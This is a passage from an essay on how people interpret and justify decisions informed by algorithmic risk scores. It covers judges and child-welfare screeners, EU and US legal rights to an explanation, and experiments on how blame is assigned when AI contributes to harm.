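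### What a decision reveals about the judge

A record of decisions contains no direct evidence of how a judge understood a score. *Man and machine* sets out the difficulty by writing X for the recorded facts that a tool uses, U for relevant facts that only the judge sees, and ε for irrelevant impressions:

tool's prediction = f(X)

judge's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

Researchers see the judge's decision, but not her prediction or the function g. The decision may also reflect aims such as deterrence or deserved punishment. A judge who detains a man with a low score may think the score is wrong, know about a weapon that isn't among the tool's inputs, want to punish him, or fear bad publicity. If she releases him, she may have read the low score normatively, as proof that release was right, or she may never have looked at it.

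It is also hard to tell whether overruling the score was a mistake. If the judge detains the man, nobody finds out what he would have done after release.

Researchers can narrow the possibilities by checking which facts go with departures from a score. *Man and machine*, by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, does this for 62 judges. Some did better than the algorithm's recommendations, and they were less likely than others to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge. The judges who did worse were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. These patterns suggest what judges paid attention to, but they don't show whether a judge took the score as a prediction, an instruction or a reason.

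### Scores as public reasons

A judge can also cite a score that played no part in the decision. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large US criminal courts about pretrial release hearings and observed 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. The 27 were 44% of the judges assigned to such hearings in the four courts.

A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Hall described the practice most openly, saying "we'll use it as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want". If a victim wanted someone locked up, Hall might say in court that the risk assessment guided the decision and that the statute and the score determined the bond. Most of the hearings Esthappan observed opened with a statement that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges would say "despite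 the" score and comment briefly on the case.

Hall's statement has the form of a justification, since it applies a legal standard to a fact about the defendant. The score may even be a good reason for release, but it did not lead to the decision if Hall had already decided to release the man. This need not matter, by Babic and colleagues' analogy with appeals courts. Selective citing is a different problem, because judges who cite the scores they agree with and dismiss the others can use scores to support almost any decision without being restrained by them.

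Judges also had reasons other than convenience to depart from scores. Judge Garcia dismissed the high score of a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack because it came from a long criminal history. In a hearing that Esthappan observed, a public defender cited a low score in arguing for release. Garcia interrupted to order detention, pointing out that the defendant had carried a gun with an extended magazine. The tool did not count weapons, so her objection was reasonable whatever her motive.

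The scores were sometimes more than an afterthought. Judge Brown said they were most useful when he had just run into court and had no time to read the whole file. The tool gave him a number without an explanation, so when he had more time, he would look for the reasons behind a high score himself to see whether he agreed with it.

Esthappan concludes that judges cite scores selectively, particularly to legitimise punitive decisions. Judges do face pressure to be punitive, because the public blames them when someone they release commits a crime but rarely notices when they detain someone harmless. Esthappan cites Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that after events such as the arrest of another released defendant for a violent crime, judges were more likely to be harsher than the scores recommended. But Hall's example concerns leniency, and a judge who detains someone with a low score has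 to argue against the score. The interviews are better evidence that judges use scores to justify their decisions publicly than that they do so mostly to punish.

Esthappan acknowledges that the judges' accounts do not systematically show how these practices affect outcomes, and recommends studying court transcripts. Researchers could count how often judges mention a score when it supports their ruling and when it does not.

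Judges also sometimes follow risk scores without agreeing with them. In a national survey by Matthew DeMichele and colleagues, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial scores, while 79% said they always or often decided in line with the recommendations. At least 16% therefore reported usually following the recommendations without usually agreeing with the scores.

An explanation might be even more useful for this purpose, since a list of factors gives a judge more to choose from than a single number, but this is conjecture because Esthappan studied scores, not explanations. Software can now write the reasons as well. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a survey in which more than 60% of 112 federal judges reported using at least one AI tool. A committee advising New York's courts has said that judges may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment, which would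 allow a program to write the reasons for a decision a judge has already made.

### A score for a child's future

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a risk score since August 2016 to help decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. A call screener gathers information about the family and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on hundreds of variables in public records and returns a number from 1 to 20. The screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor decides. If the score is 18 or higher, the supervisor must use an override process to decide against an investigation.

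Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. How much workers relied on the score depended partly on whether they had information about the family that the model lacked, what they believed the model could do better or worse than they could, and pressure from the organisation. A supervisor who opens an investigation after a score of 19 may think the child is in danger, or may want to avoid the override process.

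Workers also knew that the score predicted something other than what they had to decide. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes it as the estimated probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. A screener has to decide whether a new report calls for an investigation. A family's long history with public agencies could produce a high score even if the new report is trivial, and a child with a low score may need immediate help.

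The score predicts court-ordered removal, but the department's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as an estimate of the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". Some children suffer harm that no court hears about, and removal depends on what caseworkers and judges do as well as on what happens at home. A reader who takes the score as a measure of danger will see a stronger reason to investigate than the prediction supports.

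Workers who see only a risk score have to infer what may have raised it. In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), one worker objected that someone's imprisonment ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The worker seems to have suspected that the score gave weight to old prison records. An attribution could have shown how much such a record moved the score in a given case, but the worker would still have to judge whether it should count against a family today.

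GroupLens reports that workers reduced the racial disparities in the tool's scores, "whether they acted intentionally or not". Rittenhouse (2026) found that introducing the tool reduced disparities between Black and white children in decisions to investigate and in removals from home. These results are compatible because GroupLens compares the workers' decisions with the tool's scores, while Rittenhouse studies what changed when workers received the tool. Neither result shows how workers understood the scores. The county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) found no evidence that the tool had made individual screeners more consistent, so different workers may have read the same score differently, or one worker may have read it differently from case to case.

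Kawakami and colleagues also cite Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues' analysis of past decisions, which found encouraging evidence that workers as a group could compensate for erroneous scores. Like the intensive-care doctors who stopped dangerous doses, the workers may have relied on what they already knew. An Associated Press investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center found that the county did not let families or their attorneys know the scores, so families had no chance to catch a mistake.

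## What courts and regulators ask an explanation to do

Allegheny County kept its risk scores from the families they concerned, but laws in the EU and the United States require other institutions to explain certain decisions to a borrower, a defendant or a doctor. A law may require a description of what the model did, a justification of the decision, or enough information for someone to contest it. Most of the rules below require some description, usually so that people can contest the decision, but few require the institution to show that the decision was right.

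### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading European ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified as CK, after an automated assessment by the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that her finances were not good enough.

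CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the score. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her more than it already had. It had told her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court found that this was not enough for her to understand the score. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. Although the company had sent her nothing new, the city refused, saying the company had done its duty.

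She sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her, and the expert listed four things:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. She had good reason to check it, because the operator had turned her down as a bad risk for €10 a month even though, according to the information she had received, her credit standing was very good.

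A Vienna court asked the EU's Court of Justice how much explanation the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires when a decision about someone is fully automated. The regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that this is a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach a result such as a credit profile.

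The judges reached this conclusion in three steps. They first compared the language versions of the GDPR. Some call for useful information, others for important or intelligible information, and the judges decided that all these meanings apply together. They then pointed to another article, which requires organisations to communicate with people concisely and in plain language. Finally, they looked at the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets a person express a view on an automated decision and contest it, and nobody can do that properly without understanding the reasons for it.

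Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step passes this test, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. CK must be able to understand which of her personal data went into the decision. The judges added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

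This last suggestion is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed for this kind of reader. But the judges offered it as one thing the Vienna court might accept, not as a requirement, and they didn't say which changes a company has to report. Huang and Grote warned that a company that chooses the changes itself has an interest in choosing harmless ones.

The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. If the company calculated one score for CK's file and another for the operator, it has to explain the difference. However, the ruling gives her no good way to test the explanation herself. A separate right of access lets her check that her own data are correct. The expert's list of other people's scores would have let her check the calculation too, but the judges did not make providing such a list a general requirement.

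Trade secrets can limit what CK receives, but they do not override her right to an explanation. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's personal data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much she may see. An Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret was therefore incompatible with EU law. Sending the material to an authority or court also helps in practice, because an official with expert help can read a formula better than CK can.

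CK has a right to a description that helps her contest the decision, but the ruling does not require anyone to show that a person with her profile should be refused a €10 contract. The company that has to explain may not know whether she should be. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court had held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it. Dun & Bradstreet can explain how it produced CK's score, but the phone operator decided what score was good enough.

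### The dispute over a right to explanation

Scholars argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. The phrase appears only in the preamble, which is not binding. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that the regulation gave people a limited right to be informed about automated decision-making, but no right to have a particular decision explained. The 2025 ruling settles that this right exists but leaves much of its content open.

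Górski describes earlier decisions by an Amsterdam appeal court and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court that required only aggregate weights, meaning how much each factor counts across all cases. Those weights would have been little use to the refused borrower, for whom a missed payment counted much less than it would have for someone with a long credit history. The Court of Justice later ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the result as well as the mechanism, which made it hard to provide only aggregate weights.

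In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) point out that the GDPR and the AI Act both aim to let people contest decisions, but neither law states why contesting matters. It may matter because it corrects errors, or because letting people answer back treats them with respect even when the outcome stays the same. They argue that which reason is chosen affects what an explanation should contain, including whether a plausible approximation of the model is good enough.

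If the purpose of an explanation is to correct errors, a merely plausible account is not good enough, because it can lead the person to look for a mistake the system never made. An explanation meant to show respect also needs to be accurate. If a bank refused a borrower a loan using a model that relied on her postcode, giving her a kind and convincing but false explanation would hardly be respecting her.

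Guidelines that the European Data Protection Board endorsed come closest, within the GDPR material, to calling for a justification. Górski reports that they call on an organisation to explain how it built the profile, why it considers the categories of data pertinent, and why the profile is relevant to the decision. On this view, a bank that tells an applicant "We use the length of your credit history" would also have to explain why that length is relevant to a loan.

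### Borrowers and high-risk systems

EU borrowers have a more specific right under Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can request a clear and comprehensible explanation, which must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also give the lender their point of view and ask for a review. Unlike the GDPR right, which covers only fully automated decisions, this one applies even when a loan officer makes the final choice.

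Górski argues that only a justification can fulfil the purpose of Article 18(8). He observes that explanation tools serve the needs of developers, while consumers need knowledge they can use to protect their interests or put a case to the lender. Consumers don't get that knowledge from a list of weights or from being told that an AI system was involved. He also argues from the wording that a lender that must explain the "significance" and "effects" of the processing has to go beyond its logic. He concludes that "explanation" must include a legal justification, and that a technical explanation alone is a "regulatory fiction", meaning compliance on paper with no real effect. According to Górski, the data protection authority in Berlin was the first to require a justification of a decision that involves automated processing.

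He is persuasive about the purpose of the right but less so about its wording. The reference to the significance and effects of processing could mean only that a low score leads to a refusal. In CK's case, the Court of Justice also wanted people to be able to contest decisions, but it thought a plain description might be enough.

Article 18(3), which Górski also quotes, may support his conclusion better. It requires lenders to base their assessment on relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances that is necessary and proportionate to the loan, and a refusal can fail to meet that standard. A list of attributions can show a borrower that the bank counted her short credit history, but not why that information was necessary for a loan of that size. If she asks, the lender needs a justification to answer her.

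Article 86 of the AI Act creates a broader right. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person is entitled to obtain from the organisation a "clear and meaningful" account of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, whether or not a human made the decision. An account of the system's role would include facts that no attribution contains, such as whether a loan officer could overrule the score. It would still describe the decision rather than justify it, though "the main elements of the decision" might include the cut-off and the policy behind it.

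Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead of Article 86 to consumer loans. Article 86 would matter more to people affected by other decisions, such as job applicants or parties to a court case.

### When Article 86 begins to apply

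The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. On 27 July 2026, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems on the list that includes credit scoring, the new date is 2 December 2027.

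The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set out the duties of those who build and use them. The Omnibus did not amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so on the face of the text the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026.

Article 86 may have little effect yet, because the rule that classifies a listed system as high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III. The text supports two readings. An organisation could argue that no listed system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet cover any. A person seeking an explanation could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list, which already exists.

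Under the amended transitional rule, as it appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system already in use before the new date only if the system's design later changes significantly. An employer that keeps an old screening program unchanged could therefore argue that it never owes anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

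### The reasons on an American refusal letter

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to the specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements it, requires the lender to state the principal ones. A statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet the lender's internal standards is not enough.

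Regulation B uses "reason" in a narrow sense. Its official commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" without explaining how or why the factor counted against the applicant. Under the same commentary, a lender that scores applicants must disclose the actual factors, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with creditworthiness. The rule therefore requires a faithful description but expressly doesn't require a justification. But a letter that lists "reasons for denial" looks like one that defends the denial, so the form of the notice encourages people to read it as a justification.

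The commentary also covers the choice of reference applicant, on which the attributions in the refused-loan example depended. A lender may identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. These methods suit older scorecards that award separate points for each factor, but they are harder to apply to a model in which one factor changes the effect of another.

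In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, said that lenders break the law if they can't identify their specific reasons because their model is too complicated. In 2023 it added that a lender may not tick the nearest item on the sample form if that item doesn't reflect the real reason. The Bureau can easily withdraw this kind of guidance, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. The duty to give specific reasons doesn't depend on guidance, because it is in the Act and in Regulation B.

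### Software whose basis a doctor can check

Under a 2016 US law, software that supports clinicians' decisions is exempt from Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information about a patient or with other medical knowledge, such as guidelines. It must support or make recommendations to a health professional. Finally, it must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

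FDA guidance, revised in January 2026, calls for information that lets a doctor contest a software recommendation before acting on it. This includes a plain-language account of how the software reaches its recommendations, the data behind it and its validation results, along with the relevant facts about the patient. Software for emergencies generally doesn't qualify for the exemption from device regulation, because the doctor has no time for such a review.

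Software that analyses images fails the first condition, so it can't qualify for the exemption by showing a heatmap over a chest X-ray, however good the heatmap is. For other software, an attribution chart would probably not be enough to qualify. The chart can show a doctor how much a lunchtime reading raised an insulin dose, but the doctor needs medical evidence to judge whether the dose is right. The corrected explanations in He and colleagues' insulin study raise another difficulty, because they might give a doctor a basis to review that the model had not used.

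Few of the trials with clinicians tested whether doctors do the independent review that the rule assumes. In Jabbour's trial, most clinicians apparently made little use of maps that should have warned them. The FDA's condition concerns whether the software enables a professional to do an independent review, and a doctor who is able to do one may still not do it.

### A sentence that had to stand without the score

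In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a risk score that nobody in the courtroom could explain. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing a traffic officer. The report for the sentencing judge included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, and the judge mentioned them when sending him to prison. Loomis appealed, partly because the company treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not challenge the scores' accuracy.

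The Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check his own answers and criminal record, which were the inputs to the score, even though he could not see how the tool weighed them. But it ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the judge must give other factors that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain scores must also carry written warnings, including that the method is secret, that the predictions come from data about groups, and that some studies had raised the question of whether such scores rate minority offenders as riskier than they are.

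The judges thus required a justification but not a description of the model. In Górski's summary, secrecy was acceptable because the decision had a separate rationale. Babic and colleagues' comparison with appeals courts supports the same result, since an appeals court can check whether the stated reasons support the sentence.

Nobody can verify that the other factors are independent. A judge who sees "high risk" before reading the rest of the file may find the defendant's record more alarming as a result, then sincerely cite only the record. Esthappan's interviews with judges suggest that they can easily add a score to their public reasons or leave it out without changing the decision. A description of the tool would not solve this problem either, because it would not show how the tool affected the judge.

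### What a judge who uses AI should disclose

Judges' general duty to give reasons long predates AI. In Europe, this duty is part of the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Reasons show the parties that the judge has heard them, help them decide whether to appeal, and restrain arbitrary power.

In Europe, the minimum duty to give reasons is modest. A judge has to answer the arguments that could decide the case but may pass over others, and can sometimes just endorse a lower court's reasoning. The duty is formal, in that a judgment must contain reasons, whether or not they are correct. Brazil and Mexico require more detailed reasoning.

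It is unclear what a judge owes the parties after consulting an AI system. Metikoš and van Domselaar note that no court had yet worked out what the fair-trial rules imply for such systems. The GDPR right helps little because it covers only fully automated decisions, and a human judge still decides. Article 86 covers systems that help judges research or interpret the facts and the law, though the doubts about when it applies remain.

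Legal scholars have therefore considered extending the duty to state reasons. One proposal would have judges give both practical and technical explanations. The practical ones concern the judge's own use of the system, and would include:

- which system and version the judge used, and at what stage of the case
- how its output affected the reasoning, and whether it changed the judge's first view
- how the judge checked the output
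- for generated text, the prompts and the passages that came from the system

The technical explanations would describe the system itself. Judges would always have to explain how it works in general and, where necessary, why it produced the output in the case at hand.

The proposal could make judges check outputs more carefully, because they would have to describe the check in public. It would also give the losing party something to challenge on appeal. But the same analysis lists serious drawbacks. Most judges lack the training to explain how a model works. Explanation tools provide approximations, and judges would be vouching for them. Long technical passages could bury the legal reasoning that the parties need. Judges might have to answer for the faults of the companies that built the systems. Fuller reasons also take time, which the AI was supposed to save, and create new grounds for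 appeal, as they have in Brazil and Mexico.

These objections apply much more strongly to the technical explanations than to the practical ones. A judge doesn't need an engineer to tell her which program she used or whether she checked its citations. The judges in Yacoby and colleagues' study saw no use for a technical account of a bail tool, and judges seem unlikely to write such accounts well.

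Even the practical disclosures depend on judges knowing what influenced them. A judge may honestly believe that a language model's draft ruling left her view unchanged, even if it changed. The experiments on reliance used a simple remedy for this by having people record an answer before they saw the system's. Courts could do the same and keep the first answer on file. This fits with another suggestion in the legal literature, to keep records of how an institution chose, tested and used a system so that somebody can review the whole process later. A reviewer could then look for the system's influence instead of asking the judge to report it.

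### The refused loan under each rule

The bank in the earlier example refused an applicant who scored 0.38, below the cut-off of 0.50. The attributions were −0.135 for the missed payment and −0.085 for the short credit history. The last three rules in the table do not govern loans, so those rows apply their standards by analogy.

| Rule | What the rule requires | Would the attributions be enough? |
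|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after C-203/22 | A description that lets the person contest the decision | Probably not |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | An explanation of the logic and its effects, or a justification on Górski's view | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Only in part |
| US credit law | The principal factors behind the refusal | Yes, once the bank puts them into words |
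| FDA exemption | Enough for a professional to check the recommendation | No |
| *State v. Loomis* | Reasons that support the decision without the score | No |
| Judicial duty to state reasons | A justification that answers the main arguments | No |

Only US credit law comes close to accepting the attributions as they are. The bank could remove the numbers and write "delinquent past credit obligations" and "limited credit experience". The choice of reference applicant still matters, because a comparison with someone whose history was equally short would leave the second reason out of the letter. The first method in the official commentary guards against this by comparing the applicant with those who pass. They all have both a clean record and a long history, so the letter would include both reasons.

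The bank would better satisfy the ruling in CK's case by leaving out the attributions and reporting how different data would have changed the result. It could tell the applicant that a clean payment record would have raised her score to 0.45 and a long credit history to 0.40, both below the 0.50 cut-off, but that the two together would have given 0.60 and a loan. This explanation is short, faithful and easy to follow, and it corrects the false impression that she was refused only because of the missed payment. It also gives her enough information to contest the refusal if the bank has recorded a payment wrongly, though almost none to argue that the cut-off itself is unreasonable.

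The bank's imagined letter of justification addresses that complaint, because it defends the cut-off and names Maria Keller as the person who set it. However, the letter might not meet the GDPR standard. It states that the applicant would still have been below the cut-off without the missed payment, but not that she would have got the loan if she had also had a long credit history. The bank would need to add that information from a model explanation.

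## Who is held accountable when a system explains itself

Many writers on AI ethics expect model explanations to help hold people responsible, even though the explanations don't name anyone. They are responding to the responsibility gap, a problem that the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised. Nobody can fully predict or control a machine that learns from data, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they could not foresee or prevent. An explanation might close the gap by letting somebody understand the machine's behaviour well enough to answer for it.

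In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) challenge a view they attribute to the philosopher Scott Robbins: that explainable systems keep humans in meaningful control, so that others can trace responsibility back to designers, users and even decision subjects. Writers on medicine often make a similar claim about doctors. Blackman and Veerapen quote the argument that clinicians need explanations from an opaque system because they must be able to justify their judgments about a patient.

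Tracing a decision to a person takes two steps. The first is finding what in the model or its data produced the output, and an explanation can help with that. The second is finding who chose the data, the model or the cut-off, which depends on records that explanation tools don't produce. An attribution may show that a loan model relies on the application's file number, but not who left that number among the inputs. In the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 13 papers agreed that the clinician remains responsible, but two pointed out that vendors, developers and the designers of hospital workflows increasingly influence the decision. A heatmap on the doctor's screen doesn't show how these groups influenced it.

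### A system that appears to have reasons

Lima and colleagues argue that explanations may draw blame away from people. They start from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account, in which blaming someone means responding to the reasons that person acted on. A system that prints "refused because of a missed payment" seems to have acted on a reason, and people who find the reason bad may blame the system. An explanation could also make the system seem to have acted intentionally or to have been able to prevent the harm, and psychologists have found that both perceptions increase blame.

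People may also be blamed for decisions made about them. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations partly to give people more control over what happens to them. Lima and colleagues think this control is mostly illusory, since a loan applicant who learns that she has too little collateral can rarely do much about it. But she may still look responsible, because the lender told her what to change and she didn't change it. Developers could exploit both effects. Lima and colleagues borrow the term "agency laundering" for distancing oneself from a suspect decision by attributing it to an algorithm.

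The argument extends general research on blame to a case that the research had barely covered. Most of its evidence shows that people blame machines, but doesn't compare machines that explain themselves with machines that don't. People who blame a machine more also need not blame its developer less, just as a family can blame both the surgeon and the hospital for a death.

### Explained refusals, tested

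Three of the four researchers, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, then ran experiments on the question, reported in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023). The 1,153 US participants read about an AI system that made a decision about someone called Taylor. In each experiment, one group read no explanation, a second read an ordinary one, and a third read a discriminatory one.

| Study | Participants | Decision | Ordinary explanation | Discriminatory explanation |
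|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | Rejects a job application | Taylor lacks experience | Taylor is a woman |
| 2 | 406 | Gives an emergency patient low priority | Taylor has no earlier conditions | Taylor is a woman |
| 3 | 538 | Gives an emergency patient low priority | Taylor has no earlier conditions | Taylor is a woman, or is African American |

In the two hospital studies, Taylor either died or eventually saw a doctor and received medication. Participants rated how much blame the AI system, its developer and its user (the company or hospital) deserved on a scale from 0 to 6.

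Across the three studies, an ordinary explanation did not significantly change how much people blamed the machine, the developer or the user. A discriminatory explanation significantly changed blame for the developer and the user, but not for the machine. In the hiring study, the type of explanation accounted for about 17% of the variation in blame for the developer, 8% for the user and 1% for the machine. Blame for the hospital depended more on whether Taylor died.

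In these results, explanations neither made people blame the machine more, as the 2022 argument had predicted they would, nor made them hold humans more responsible, as supporters of explanations had hoped. Blame for the machine depended mainly on whether participants thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. Those whose written comments pointed to the machine's own role gave it about 1.8 points more blame than others did. They also gave the developer 0.3 points more, so they were not shifting blame from the developer to the machine.

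The discriminatory explanations support a modest version of the tracing claim. When an explanation reveals that something is wrong, people blame those who built and used the system more. The explanation serves as evidence of wrongdoing, as it did in the legal and philosophical arguments about discrimination.

The experiments used one-sentence explanations and imagined cases. The survey questions also named the developer and the user, so the results can't show whether people would have thought of the developer unprompted. No question covered how much blame Taylor deserved, so the worry about decision subjects remains untested. Lima and colleagues cite one early experiment with a different result, in which people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake.

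### When the shares have to add up to 100%

Juries often have to divide fault, so a larger share for one party means a smaller share for another. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, such as leaking an unpublished manuscript. The participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again.

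Three participants gave identical answers about the manuscript the first time and then reallocated the AI's 15% in different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

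Participant A gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. Participant B scaled up everyone's share in proportion:

new share = 100 × old share / (100 − AI's share)

For the victim, this is 100 × 10 / 85, or about 12%. Participant C moved fault onto the victim and the user, and reduced the deployer's share. That would cost a real victim money, because courts in most US states reduce compensation by the victim's own share of fault.

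Of the 190 participants who passed the checks, 69 blamed the AI in at least one case. In 71 of the 97 judgments that gave the AI some fault, participants later moved part of its share to the victim or the user. In 26 of 95, the victim or the user received more blame than proportional scaling would have given them. No group repeated the task without the news about the AI, so some of these people may have just changed their minds on a second try.

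Nguyen and colleagues did not vary explanations, so they can't show that explaining a decision causes any of this. Their results do make one part of the 2022 argument more plausible, that people who blame a machine will not necessarily blame the company behind it. Another part looks weaker, because participants who credited everyday AI systems with more capacity for planning and self-control were barely more likely to blame the AI in the cases (a correlation of 0.12, which could be zero).

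Other experiments suggest that people can also hold humans more responsible when AI is involved. In four studies with 1,801 participants, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people held a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports that when someone followed advice, participants shifted slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one. But in the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants blamed an AI system more than the person using it. All three results could be true, because the first two come from replacing a human with an AI in the same role, while the third compares an AI with its user.

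### Doctors who follow or overrule the machine

Lawyers have worried that doctors will ignore good AI advice for fear of being sued. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a fictional cancer patient whose condition worsened after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts in such cases.

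| AI's advice and doctor's response | 1,202 US laypeople | 1,358 German laypeople | 248 German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

The second and third rows describe a doctor who departed from standard care. US laypeople and German physicians judged that doctor significantly more reasonable when the AI had recommended the departure, but German laypeople did not. For the first two groups, then, the advice itself worked as a partial justification.

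How a doctor reached a decision can matter as much as whether she agreed with the AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a patient's brain after an AI system had correctly flagged it. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result displayed, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when she had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The mistake and its consequences were the same in both cases, but jurors apparently gave the radiologist credit for forming an independent opinion first.

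Information about the tool's general reliability also affects blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleeding. Half of the jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did after learning how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong.

None of these malpractice experiments compared advice with an explanation to advice without one. An explanation might hurt a doctor who overrules correct advice, because the patient's lawyer could show the jury the reasons she ignored. It might help her if the explanation was visibly wrong and she said so in her notes.

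### Reassurance without scrutiny

People tend to see decisions by machines as less fair than the same decisions by humans. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia) called this the human-AI fairness gap and found it in people's views of robot judges. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a human reviewer would close it. In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say.

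Adding the human eliminated the gap, even when that person barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", where nominal oversight makes a seriously flawed algorithm look legitimate.

This study tested human review, not explanations. It suggests that many people take comfort from a human's presence without asking how much that human did. Explanations might reassure people in the same way, but that needs separate evidence.

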